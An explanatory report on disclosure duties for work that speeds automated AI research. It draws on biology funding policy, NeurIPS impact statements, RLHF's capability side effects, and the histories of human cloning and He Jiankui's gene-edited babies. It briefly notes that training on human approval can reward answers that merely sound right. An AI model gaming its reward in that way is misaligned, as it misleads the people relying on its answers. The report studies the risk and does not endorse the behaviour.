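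This definition is no longer current. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July, and the National Institutes of Health's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives its release date as 28 July.

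The new policy prohibits federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Research that "could potentially" do so needs an independent review. The drafters dropped the list of pathogens and the term "reasonably anticipated", but they reused the old explanation of that term, word for word, to explain "has the potential". An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work continues until agencies issue guidance and set up the new reviews.

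Everyone who applies for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether the proposed research meets the definitions, and reviewers may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If funded work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead scientist must stop and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise such a result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, even if they never considered whether it met the definition. A similar rule would cover the coding-agent team's unexpected result, but it would require the team to report to a funder rather than to the public.

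The policy's treatment of software would be harder to copy for AI research. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless an institution, person or country on a government list of concern is involved. It applies once a researcher plans to make what was designed. A biological design has to be made in a laboratory before it becomes dangerous, whereas an AI agent can often design a training experiment and run it the same afternoon.

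### What authors wrote when a conference asked them

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, required every paper, whatever its topic, to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, came with the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

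The organisers let authors opt out if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". For a contested capability like automated AI research, this exempts the wrong work. A better way of training any model has no particular application but may speed up AI as a whole, whereas a method for sorting medical scans, which has an obvious application, probably does little to speed it up. Ashurst and colleagues found that about 10% of papers opted out overall. Most theorists wrote something even though they were allowed not to, but the opt-out rate was still 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, the study of methods like those that train AI models, compared with 2% in work on applications.

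Authors also tended to emphasise benefits. The average statement used words akin to "positive" 4.6 times and words akin to "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word, but a closer reading of 300 of the statements also suggests this emphasis. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that some mentioned only benefits or denied that there were any negative effects.

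Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted the consequences that authors discussed into eleven kinds, including privacy, bias, jobs and the environment. The most common was efficiency, which appeared in 30% of statements. Authors usually presented it as a benefit, sometimes adding that it would save money or energy. More efficient training also lets developers build more capable models with the same computers, but none of the eleven kinds was about bringing more powerful AI closer. Authors had thought much less about what their method would help other researchers build than about who might use it.

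Some of the excuses in these statements closely match the five tests. In 9% of the sample, authors said their work was theoretical and so had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 10%, authors also called their work theoretical but discussed indirect or possible effects, so the same kind of research led people to opposite conclusions. One team argued that its method improved existing capabilities without introducing a "radical new capability", and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology "already available to anyone". That may well be true of that paper, but it could also be true of every paper in a long series that ends with a capability nobody had before.

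Authors had little reason to work harder on the statements, since the official guidance said that organisers would not reject a paper solely because of one. In a survey of 50 researchers that both studies cite, most had spent less than two hours on theirs. Zhang and colleagues note that the conference did reject four papers on ethical grounds that year, after ethics advisers had reviewed them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) had warned that the statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It recommended that researchers consider a project's impact before starting it, but a statement written that early would have missed the coding-agent team's result.

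In 2021 the conference dropped the separate statement and gave authors a checklist, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" This wording no longer encourages authors to fill the space with benefits, but they can answer it with one word, and any discussion now counts towards the page limit, although the organisers allowed an extra page. Ashurst and colleagues caution that a single year with little guidance cannot show what impact statements might achieve, and they call for clearer expectations. For disclosing work on contested capabilities, the question should be much narrower, such as "Does this work make AI agents better at AI research, and on what test?", which authors could not easily answer with a paragraph about privacy.

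### Adding up small contributions

Suppose a regulator tries to measure the size of a contribution directly. It defines the *expected acceleration* of a piece of work as the probability that the work speeds up the arrival of automated AI research, multiplied by the number of months it would save if it did. All the figures below are invented.

| Work | Probability | Months saved | Expected acceleration (months) |
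|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Research-agent benchmark | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Private result on multi-day experiments | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |

The kernel will almost certainly save time, but only about three days. The private result probably won't save any, but it could save half a year if the company can use its agent to improve the next one. With a reporting threshold of 0.5 months, only the company has to report, which matches intuition.

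Suppose that thirty university groups each publish a benchmark like the one in the table. Together the benchmarks contribute 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 months, nearly four times as much as the private result, and none of the groups has to report. This total is probably too high, since the thirtieth benchmark is unlikely to help as much as the first. But even if overlap removed two-thirds of the effect, the remaining 1.5 months would exceed the private result.

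Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would cover the benchmarks, but it would not solve the problem. The regulator would receive thirty reports, each describing a small advance that its authors had already published, and somebody would still have to work out the total advance, which is what the public doesn't know. A duty on individual authors cannot provide that total, because no author knows what the other twenty-nine are doing or how their work fits together.

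Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) note in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety engineers used to look for the root cause of a failure, but that in complex systems many factors usually contribute, some of them indirectly. They use this to defend safety research that does not fix any particular failure. The same point applies to research that adds to a danger without being its main cause.

The duty should have two levels. Researchers who make small contributions could answer one or two standard questions when they publish, and a funder, conference or public body could use all the answers to report each year on the field's progress. The American biology policy already has a version of this for officials. Research institutions must tell their main federal funder every year about relevant work that other sources paid for, and the funding agencies include that information in annual reports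 to the White House. NeurIPS had almost everything it needed for a public version in 2020, but a separate group of researchers had to assemble its broader impact statements into a dataset.

If a large company makes thirty small improvements itself, its executives can find out what they add up to, so it cannot plead ignorance as the thirty university groups can. If the threshold applied to each project separately, the company could also avoid reporting its 1.2-month result by dividing it into three projects worth 0.4 months each. The threshold should therefore apply to the company's combined work. One possible measure, which some developers already publish, is the share of a company's research now done by AI systems.

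A more serious problem with the formula is that nobody knows the probability, and the company that estimates it may prefer not to disclose. If the company puts the chance at 0.05 instead of 0.2, the expected acceleration from its result falls to 0.3 months and it no longer has to disclose. An outsider could hardly prove the lower figure wrong. Regulators could use rough estimates like these to decide which kinds of result matter, but the duty itself should depend on something an assessor can check, such as how long an agent can work on AI experiments and how often a person has to help.

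### Safety research that also raises capability

Some of the most difficult cases come from research meant to make AI safer, which can also increase a model's general abilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika call these side effects *capabilities externalities*. They do not think greater ability is bad in itself. A more intelligent model may avoid mistakes more easily, but it may also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it, so the overall effect on safety is unclear.

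The standard dispute is over *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In its usual form, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the original model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers can present this as a safety method because it trains the model toward something closer to what people want.

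Hendrycks and Mazeika object that training a model on human preferences can also advance its capabilities, depending on which preferences it learns. People judging summaries, answers and computer code tend to choose the better summary and the code that works. Training on those choices can amount to making the model more intelligent, because "users prefer smarter models". Researchers may describe the preferences as human values, but the result is also a better product. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have safety researchers model lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge, or work on narrower goals. For example, someone who wants truthful models could work on honesty instead of general accuracy.

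There is a good case on the other side. A model that does not do what people ask is hard to control and hard to sell, so some overlap between safety and usefulness is unavoidable. Researchers also need to learn how training on human approval goes wrong, for instance by rewarding answers that merely sound right, and they can learn this best by trying it on capable models. Companies would have had strong commercial reasons to develop something similar anyway. Developers may also not adopt a safety method that makes a model much less useful.

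Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate part of this defence, replying that many neglected safety problems need no progress in capabilities, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field make models more capable and study the results afterwards. This is sensible advice for someone choosing a new project, but it is less convincing about RLHF. If safety researchers had waited, the first people to use the method widely might have been those least interested in how it fails. Whether the gain in understanding was worth the gain in capability depends on how much sooner the method arrived because of safety researchers, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

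People on both sides could still accept the same disclosure rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general capabilities on standard tests, such as recognising images or playing video games. Their example is *anomaly detection*, which helps a system notice unfamiliar situations. Ordinary image-recognition models get better at it as they become more accurate, so a researcher who reports only better detection may just have built a more accurate model. To show a distinct gain in safety, the researcher has to show that detection improved more than it would have from greater accuracy alone.

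A paper on RLHF would report how much less often the model gives harmful answers and how much better it writes code. Performance on image recognition and video games reveals little about a model's ability to automate AI research, so the paper should now also measure how well the model carries out AI experiments. These results would show how the method changed the tested model, but not how many companies would later adopt the method, which could matter far more.

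Hendrycks and Mazeika address their proposal to safety researchers, who have a particular reason to show that they are reducing risk. A general duty would have to cover other developers too. It would be odd if someone who improved an agent to make it safer had to report the effect on its research ability, while the coding-agent team, which improved its agent to sell it, did not. Exempting safety research would also be a mistake, because a company could describe almost any training on its customers' preferences as work on human values.

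## What did scientists disclose on the way to human cloning?

Between 1993 and 2018, several teams of biologists brought human cloning closer, though none gave that as their aim. They wanted to treat infertility, improve livestock, grow replacement tissue for patients or breed monkeys for medical research. Like the coding-agent team's work, theirs was adjacent to a contested capability. The teams differed in when they told the public about their work and how frankly they described it.

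*Reproductive cloning* means making a cloned embryo to produce a child, while *research cloning* means making one to obtain cells or knowledge. Nearly every government and scientific body that considered reproductive cloning opposed it, but opinion on research cloning was divided.

### One technique with two uses

Both kinds of cloning begin with *somatic cell nuclear transfer*. The President's Council on Bioethics described the steps in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report to President George W. Bush. A scientist removes the nuclear DNA from an egg and inserts the nucleus of an ordinary body cell from the animal or person she wants to copy. She then uses chemicals or an electric current to start the egg dividing. If this works, the egg resets the nucleus, and DNA from a skin cell, for example, begins to direct the development of an embryo. After about six days the embryo is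 a *blastocyst*, a hollow ball of about 100 cells.

Until then, nobody has to decide how the embryo will be used. To produce a child, a doctor would transfer it to a woman's uterus, as fertility clinics do with other embryos. To obtain *embryonic stem cells*, which can grow into any tissue in the body, a researcher takes the blastocyst apart, which destroys it. The cells would closely match the person who supplied the nucleus, so researchers hoped that patients could receive tissue grown from the cells without rejecting it.

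Research cloning shortens the path to a cloned child because producing one first requires a healthy cloned human embryo. According to The New Atlantis' *The Case Against Cloning-for-Biomedical-Research*, which opposes all human cloning, creating the embryo is the most technically challenging part, and transferring it to a uterus would likely be much like any other IVF transfer.

Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) reported in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* that 62% of the fetuses died before birth in the sheep experiments that produced Dolly, compared with an estimated 6% after natural mating. Scientists can study these losses only by trying to bring clones to term, which they do in animals. Someone trying to clone a person could therefore learn the first half of the process from research cloning in humans and the whole process from animal cloning.

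### Splitting embryos in 1993

On 13 October 1993 Jerry Hall, a reproductive biologist at George Washington University, told a meeting of the American Fertility Society in Montreal that his team had made several human embryos out of one. The team separated the cells of 17 embryos, which had two to eight cells each, and coated each cell with a gel made from seaweed to replace the natural coat that an embryo needs. This produced 48 embryos. The method imitates the way identical twins arise and does not use nuclear transfer, so it could copy an embryo but not an adult. More than one sperm had fertilised each of the original eggs, so the embryos could never have become babies, and the team discarded them all within six days. Hall wanted to help couples who produce too few embryos for IVF to have a good chance of working.

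Hall told his colleagues openly what he had done. According to BioWorld, the title of his talk began "Experimental Cloning of Human Polyploid Embryos", and the society awarded it a prize. The public heard about the work eleven days later, when the New York Times put the story on its front page. That weekend the Roanoke Times reported that Hall and his supervisor, Robert Stillman, had declined to be interviewed.

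Accounts of their intentions conflict. The journalist Liz Hunt (1993), in *Clone first, discuss ethics afterwards*, quotes Hall as saying that somebody was bound to do the experiment, and that his team had decided to do it openly and "get the ethical discussion moving". Elmer-Dewitt, in *Cloning*, a report for TIME, describes both men as completely taken aback by the reaction. They seem not to have been hiding the work, since they put "cloning" in their title, but they would probably have spoken to reporters if they had wanted a national debate. Perhaps they expected a discussion only among fertility specialists, but the Vatican and the president of France also responded.

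In a TIME/CNN poll of 500 Americans that week, three in four disapproved of human cloning and 46% wanted to make it a crime. Hall said he would not implant any cloned embryos until the society had written guidelines, and the society replied that guidelines should be national. The United States had no national body to write them. Another fertility doctor, Joe Massey, had already discovered this when he tried to give early notice of his work on splitting embryos by asking the society's ethics committee for advice. The committee sent him to a national advisory board, which declined to help because his work had no federal funding.

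The publicity also exposed a problem with the experiment's approval. Early reports said that the university's review board had approved the experiment, but an inquiry later found that the approval was not valid. The researchers were reprimanded and ordered to destroy their data.

### Dolly

The Roslin Institute near Edinburgh studies farm animals. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues there wanted a better way to alter the genes of sheep and cattle, partly so that the animals would produce medicines in their milk. The existing method was to inject copies of a gene into fertilised eggs, but only 2–3% of the eggs produced an animal that carried it. If they could grow an animal from a cell in a dish, they could alter the cell and check the result first. They also wanted to know whether an adult cell keeps all the genetic information needed to build an animal.

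To make Dolly, scientists took cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and starved them of nutrients for five days, which stopped their growth and made them easier to reset to an embryonic state. They fused 277 of these cells with eggs whose nuclei had been removed. Only 29 developed far enough to transfer, and the 13 ewes that received them produced one lamb, born on 5 July 1996.

The public found out on 23 February 1997, nearly eight months after Dolly's birth. Griffin, who was Roslin's assistant director, writes in *Dolly* that the scientists needed a few weeks to finish the experiments and several months to write the paper and get it accepted by Nature. The journal planned to release the news on a Wednesday evening, but the Observer printed it the Sunday before. Its story, *Scientists clone adult sheep*, available from The Guardian, wrongly dated the birth to a few weeks earlier. The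 delay seems to have been normal for a scientific paper, and nothing in Griffin's account suggests that Roslin considered warning a government first.

The paper discusses livestock and cell biology and does not mention cloning people, but Roslin's staff spoke more frankly about it elsewhere. Griffin called it "grossly unethical" to try the technique on women at that stage, because several lambs had died late in pregnancy or soon after birth. He predicted that if anyone did try it, it would be fertility clinics in the United States or the Far East.

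Specialists already had some notice, and an attentive biologist could have foreseen Dolly. In March 1996, before her birth, the same group published a paper on lambs cloned from embryo cells and suggested that the technique might work with many kinds of more specialised cell. Officials had not foreseen this, and when an expert panel on embryo research at the US National Institutes of Health reported in 1994, less than two years before Dolly was born, it had considered nuclear transfer only from embryos. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* quotes a footnote in which the panel blamed popular ideas of cloning on science fiction.

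Within days, President Bill Clinton gave his National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to report, barred federal money for cloning people, and asked private researchers to observe a voluntary moratorium. The funding ban changed little, because Congress had already stopped federal funding for research that created embryos. MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly* said the moratorium "stops nothing", since nobody was known to be trying to clone a person. The Commission concluded that creating a child by cloning was morally unacceptable for the time being. It recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years and leave other research alone, but Congress never passed one.

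### Human embryos for stem cells

In 1998 researchers at the University of Wisconsin obtained the first lines of human embryonic stem cells, which gave biologists a medical reason to clone human embryos. Advanced Cell Technology (ACT), a company in Massachusetts, was among the first to try. Three of its scientists describe their attempt in the Scientific American article *The First Human Cloned Embryo*. They used 71 eggs from seven volunteers, and on 13 October 2001 they saw dividing embryos under the microscope. The most developed embryo reached six cells before it died.

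ACT had told other researchers that it was pursuing human therapeutic cloning before it produced any embryos. Its scientists published an article called "Human Therapeutic Cloning" in 1999 and one on the ethics of the idea in 2000. A board of outside advisers that the company had chosen considered the experiment and recommended going ahead. ACT announced the result on 25 November 2001, six weeks after seeing the embryos, and supported restrictions on reproductive cloning until the safety and ethical questions were resolved.

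ACT gave much earlier and fuller notice than Roslin had, but it was less careful in describing its progress. Its scientists wrote that the result, together with some unfertilised eggs they had induced to divide, represented "the dawn of a new age in medicine". They had no stem cells, and their cloned embryo had stopped dividing about 94 cells short of a blastocyst.

The announcement revived calls for a ban. In July 2001 the House of Representatives had passed a ban on all human cloning, including research cloning. In the week after ACT's announcement, news reports listed in Scientific American's *In the News* described a Senate divided over "therapeutic cloning". Bush created his Council on 28 November, three days after the announcement, though he had promised it in August.

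In February 2004 Hwang Woo Suk of Seoul National University claimed that his team had cloned human embryos and extracted stem cells from one, which ACT had been unable to do. The team's paper described the method in detail. Kolata (2004), in *Cloning Creates Human Embryos*, reported that the scientists' goal was to understand and treat disease and "not to clone humans", but added that their work made a cloned baby suddenly more feasible. In 2005 Hwang claimed to have made stem cells that matched individual patients.

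He had fabricated data and manipulated images in both papers, and Science retracted them in January 2006. Later tests indicated that his first stem cells came from an egg that had divided without fertilisation, not from a clone. He had also pressed junior members of his laboratory to donate eggs. For almost two years, legislators and the public wrongly believed that research cloning worked in humans. Anyone who relied on Hwang's announcements to judge how close a cloned child was would have been misled, as would any rival who hurried to catch up.

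The real result came from Oregon, where Masahito Tachibana, Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues reported on 15 May 2013 that they had made stem cells from cloned human embryos. Central Florida Public Media's *Scientists Clone Human Embryos To Make Stem Cells* (2013) described this as a long-sought step towards treating many diseases. One of their procedures succeeded almost one time in five, whereas researchers had expected to need perhaps hundreds of eggs for a single line of cells. Two other teams cloned human embryos in 2014, using cells from older adults.

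In the university's announcement, Mitalipov said that reproductive cloning was not his team's focus and that he did not believe others could use the findings to advance it. He had some grounds for this, since his laboratory had tried to produce cloned monkeys with 67 embryos, and the only pregnancy to reach a heartbeat had failed on day 81, about halfway through. But a method that needs far fewer human eggs would help someone trying to clone a child, even if other obstacles remained. It would have been more accurate, and about as reassuring, to say that his work had made the first half of the process easier and that the second half had so far failed in monkeys.

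### Cloned monkeys

In January 2018 Zhen Liu and colleagues in Shanghai announced two cloned macaques, the first primates cloned by the method used for Dolly. *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models* describes how they improved the method, mainly by treating the embryos with substances that alter the proteins DNA is wound around, which makes the nucleus easier to reset. The team aimed to supply medical researchers with genetically uniform monkeys.

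Mu-ming Poo, who directed the institute, was the most explicit of these scientists about where the work led. He told reporters that the technical barrier to cloning primates, including humans, was now broken, and that his institute had no intention of cloning people. Someone worried about reproductive cloning would have wanted to know both things, and neither helps anyone clone a person, although the scientific paper did disclose the method.

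In *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) transferred 325 embryos into 65 surrogate mothers and obtained five monkeys. At that rate, one cloned baby would take 65 embryos and 13 surrogates, though nobody knows what the rate would be in humans. The Shanghai group extended its research to rhesus macaques in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Techniques pass easily between cloning to produce animals and cloning to produce stem cells. In *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts* (2025), for example, another team made stem cells from cloned marmoset embryos using the same kind of enzyme that had helped to produce the macaques.

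### "Therapeutic" and "reproductive"

By 2001 the two sides also disagreed about what to call research cloning. Scientists who wanted to do it usually called it "therapeutic cloning", to distinguish it from "reproductive cloning". ACT defended the distinction and was annoyed that people who wanted to clone babies had borrowed the term "therapeutic", arguing that a cloned child would treat a couple's infertility. Others avoided the word "cloning" and spoke of "nuclear transplantation to produce stem cells". Some bills in Congress defined cloning as the transfer of a cloned embryo to a uterus, so making the embryo did not count as cloning.

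The New Atlantis calls the distinction between reproductive and therapeutic cloning "spurious". Critics of the distinction argue that all cloning is reproductive because it creates a new human organism, and that therapeutic cloning had no patients to treat and would never be therapeutic for the embryo. They also object that the two terms make one technique sound like two, so listeners may not realise that progress in one is progress in the other.

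Defenders could reply that the purpose of cloning matters morally. The Council listed five worries about cloned children, including the burden of growing up as a copy of someone else and confused family relations. Most of these arise only if a child is born, so people who see no great wrong in destroying an early embryo can consistently oppose reproductive cloning and support research cloning. But those who believe the embryo is already a human being may think research cloning is worse, because it always ends in the embryo's death.

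The Council rejected both of the usual terms in favour of "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research", which are clumsy but state the purpose and keep the word "cloning". This was sensible, because each side was right about something. The defenders of research cloning had a real moral distinction, but the word "therapeutic" described only what the scientists hoped to do and left out what they had made easier for others. A duty of candour would have required the scientists to mention that both kinds of cloning begin with the same step, but not to agree that research cloning was wrong.

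### The President's Council and the United Nations

In July 2002, the Council unanimously reported that cloning to produce children was unethical and that federal law should ban it indefinitely, whoever paid for it. Its members thought it unsafe and doubted that anyone could ethically make it safe, because the experiments needed to do so would put children at risk.

The members divided over research cloning. Seven wanted to permit it under strict federal regulation. Most of them gave the early embryo some moral weight and would have stopped all research on it at 14 days, while a few saw no special problem. Ten members recommended a four-year moratorium. Some hoped to make it permanent. Others wanted time to write regulations, and argued that supporters of the research would have little incentive to help while they were free to proceed. The ten also wanted scientists to use the time for animal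 studies that might show whether the promised treatments were realistic. Seriously ill patients had reason to object, since four years is a long time for them.

Legislation was difficult because reproductive cloning and research cloning both begin with the creation of a cloned embryo. The President's Council on Bioethics observed that forbidding this step would arguably be the most effective way to prevent cloned children, but it would also end the research. A ban only on transferring cloned embryos to a uterus would allow the research, but opponents such as The New Atlantis called this "morally odious" because it would condemn every cloned embryo to death. Each side could block the other's bill, so Congress failed to ban reproductive cloning, although almost no member supported such cloning.

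Much the same happened at the United Nations, where France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. A group of countries including the United States wanted it to cover research cloning too, and the negotiators could not agree. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a Declaration on Human Cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The declaration is not binding, and countries that allow research cloning could say that theirs was compatible with both.

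### Did the announcements change anything?

Some countries legislated after Dolly, including Japan, which banned human cloning by law in 2000, according to *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics*. But several had acted long before. When Hall announced his result in 1993, the same experiment could have led to five years in prison in Germany, and Britain had a regulator that refused to license cloning. These countries had debated embryo research in general during the 1980s, so they did not need a warning about a particular technique.

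Dolly revealed a gap in British law. A 1990 statute prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell taken from an embryo, but Roslin had replaced the nucleus of an egg. In November 2001 a court ruled that the statute did not cover embryos made this way, and within weeks Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation. The second law will last longer because it bans the outcome people wanted to prevent, not just one way of reaching it. Parliament had known about the new method for nearly five years but acted quickly only after the court ruled.

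The same notice led to less action in the United States. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes a 1998 letter in which the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over attempts to clone a human being and said it would refuse permission. The agency sent the letter only to the review boards of research institutions and did nothing further. Whether an announcement leads to a decision seems to depend largely on whether someone already has the job of deciding.

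The announcements mostly came too late for anyone to decide whether related work should happen. Dolly was seven months old when people began to debate whether scientists should clone mammals from adult cells. The notice was early enough for human reproductive cloning. Griffin wrote that society had time to consider which uses it would accept, and he was right, since scientists needed another 21 years to clone primates with the technique. That delay was unplanned and existed because cloning turned out to be difficult. An AI company whose agent has just learned to run experiments may not have a similar delay.

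There has been no verified birth of a cloned child, though people may have tried. In 2002 at least one doctor claimed to have started several cloned pregnancies, and hoaxers later claimed births, all without evidence. The United States has a large private fertility industry and no federal ban, yet no verified cloned child has been born there either, which is a reason to doubt that the early warnings and the laws explain the absence.

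Other explanations seem stronger. More than 90% of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy in animals had failed by 2002, and many of the animals born alive were deformed or ill. Human eggs are scarce, and the women who supply them take medical risks. After 2006, researchers could turn adult cells into something like embryonic stem cells without eggs or embryos. This removed much of the reason for research cloning, and Wilmut moved to the new method in 2008.

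Above all, hardly anyone wants a clone. Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?* quotes the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge as saying that nobody has suggested a good reason to make one. A clone of a dead child would be a different child, and most infertile couples have better options. Professional disapproval must have helped, but it cannot explain much by itself, since it did not prevent the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. People hold back much more easily when what is forbidden is dangerous, expensive and of little use to them.

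## Which early-notice rules came out of later biotechnology disputes, and would they work for AI?

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on to descendants. By 2015 biologists had largely agreed not to make babies this way. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* recounts that a summit in Washington that December concluded that going ahead would be "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about the risks and there was "broad societal consensus". Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Dozens of people had known or suspected what he was doing, and some of the rules proposed afterwards were meant to get such people to speak up.

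### The people who knew about He Jiankui

He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable CCR5. This gene produces a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. The fathers in the trial had HIV, but clinics can already wash a father's sperm to keep him from passing on the virus, so the edit could protect the children only from infection later in life.

Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, reconstructed who knew about He Jiankui's trial before the news came out. Ryan Ferrell, the scientist's publicist, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected. They included a Nobel laureate, contributors to an influential American report on genome editing and at least one Chinese politician. In January 2018 Matthew Porteus, a children's cancer specialist at Stanford, spent at least half an hour telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong,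 and assumed afterwards that he had talked him out of it. William Hurlbut, a physician at Stanford, hoped a friendly relationship with He Jiankui would slow him down. Neither realised that the trial was well under way and had already included one failed attempt to start a pregnancy.

In April 2018 several others learned by email that a woman was pregnant. Craig Mello, the Nobel laureate, replied that the experiment risked the child's health without meeting a real medical need, and wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Mello remained an adviser to He Jiankui's biotech company until the experiment became public, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese scientist He Jiankui told US Nobelist about gene-edited babies*. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, says he discouraged the experiment and then urged He Jiankui to follow proper ethical procedures. Quake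 sent congratulations when he heard about the pregnancy. Michael Deem, another former supervisor, attended a meeting where couples considered consent forms. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams notes a later allegation that Deem regularly received data from the trial, which Deem denies through his lawyers.

Some of these scientists later said they had felt uneasy but had not been sure what He Jiankui intended (Kofler 2019, *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*). His own statements added to the confusion. At a meeting in California in early 2017, he called it "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems. Five weeks later, he applied for a hospital's approval to create them. That July, he told a conference that the field should move slowly, but did not mention that he was already recruiting couples. A duty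 of candour would have applied to both talks because he had chosen to speak about where the work was going.

Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, thought the confidants had an ethical responsibility to speak up, but not a legal one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). Speaking up in January 2018 might have alerted Chinese officials before the twins' mother became pregnant. A report in April would have been too late for the twins, but it might have prevented a second woman's pregnancy with an edited baby, which He Jiankui revealed in November. However, the geneticist George Church suspects that the Chinese government knew all along. If he is right, only a public statement could have helped.

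An AI company also has confidants, such as investors, academic advisers and outside testers. Anyone who heard about the gene-editing trial knew that most scientists opposed it. But an investor who hears that a coding agent has spent three days on AI experiments has no agreed rule to judge this by, and she might approve. Private disapproval also seems to be a weak check, since Porteus, Hurlbut and Mello each tried to change the mind of the scientist running the trial, and he could ignore each of them.

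### A notice period before use

In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 colleagues published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in Nature. Countries would voluntarily pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, for which Lander and colleagues suggested five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first took four steps, which BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing* summarises:

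1. It gives public notice that it is considering the use.
2. It takes part in international consultation for a set period, perhaps two years.
3. It shows in a transparent evaluation that the use is justified.
4. It establishes that its own society broadly agrees.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* points out that each country would keep the right to make its own decision. Other countries could therefore object but not veto. The pledge would not cover editing ordinary body cells to treat a patient, or laboratory research on edited embryos, as long as nobody transferred one to a uterus.

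Under this proposal, a government must give notice when it is considering approval, so scientists don't have to guess where their research will lead. The notice also comes before the act, whereas the public was due to learn about Dolly the sheep only when the paper was published.

Critics said such a rule would not have stopped He Jiankui. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes opponents who note that he "acted secretively" and against a clear scientific consensus. They are probably right about him, but the rule could still have helped people like Porteus. Porteus had to argue with his visitor about medical need and ethics panels. Under a notice rule, he could have asked whether China had given notice, and the answer would have been no.

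Other critics wanted a different kind of rule. Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent CRISPR editing, did not sign the call for a moratorium, although her former collaborator Emmanuelle Charpentier did. According to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published*, Doudna backed national science academies' efforts to set international standards. Such standards define acceptable ways for a clinic to edit embryos, while a notice period gives people time to ask whether anyone should edit them at all. The German Ethics Council had already noticed expert opinion shifting from forbidding the practice until the risks were known to permitting it once they were.

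Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubt that either a moratorium or ordinary law would work. They would prefer researchers and clinicians to develop an "informed adaptive consensus", backed by existing indirect regulation. But He Jiankui broke the consensus that existed in 2018 while sixty people more or less knew what he was doing. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos* objects instead that strict conditions would stifle a young science with great potential benefits. It also describes a five-year international moratorium as if one had taken effect, but governments never jointly adopted the Lander plan.

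In one small case, a scientist announced a plan and an authority with the power to refuse it did so in time, as advocates of early notice hope will happen. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, had publicly announced that he wanted to make gene-edited babies. In July 2019 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked national authorities to refuse any request to use heritable editing in the clinic. Russia's health ministry responded that existing rules restricted such work and that it would not approve Rebrikov's plan, according to WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021). WHO takes some credit for the refusal, which came before anyone was pregnant, but nobody can say what the ministry would have done otherwise.

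The most difficult part of the Lander plan to copy for AI is its exemption for laboratory research. An edited embryo in a dish affects no future child, so biologists could study it freely and give notice only before using it. In automated AI research, studying the capability often means using it. When the coding-agent team lets its agent run experiments on new training methods, the research is itself the activity that people are worried about, so a laboratory exemption would cover nearly everything.

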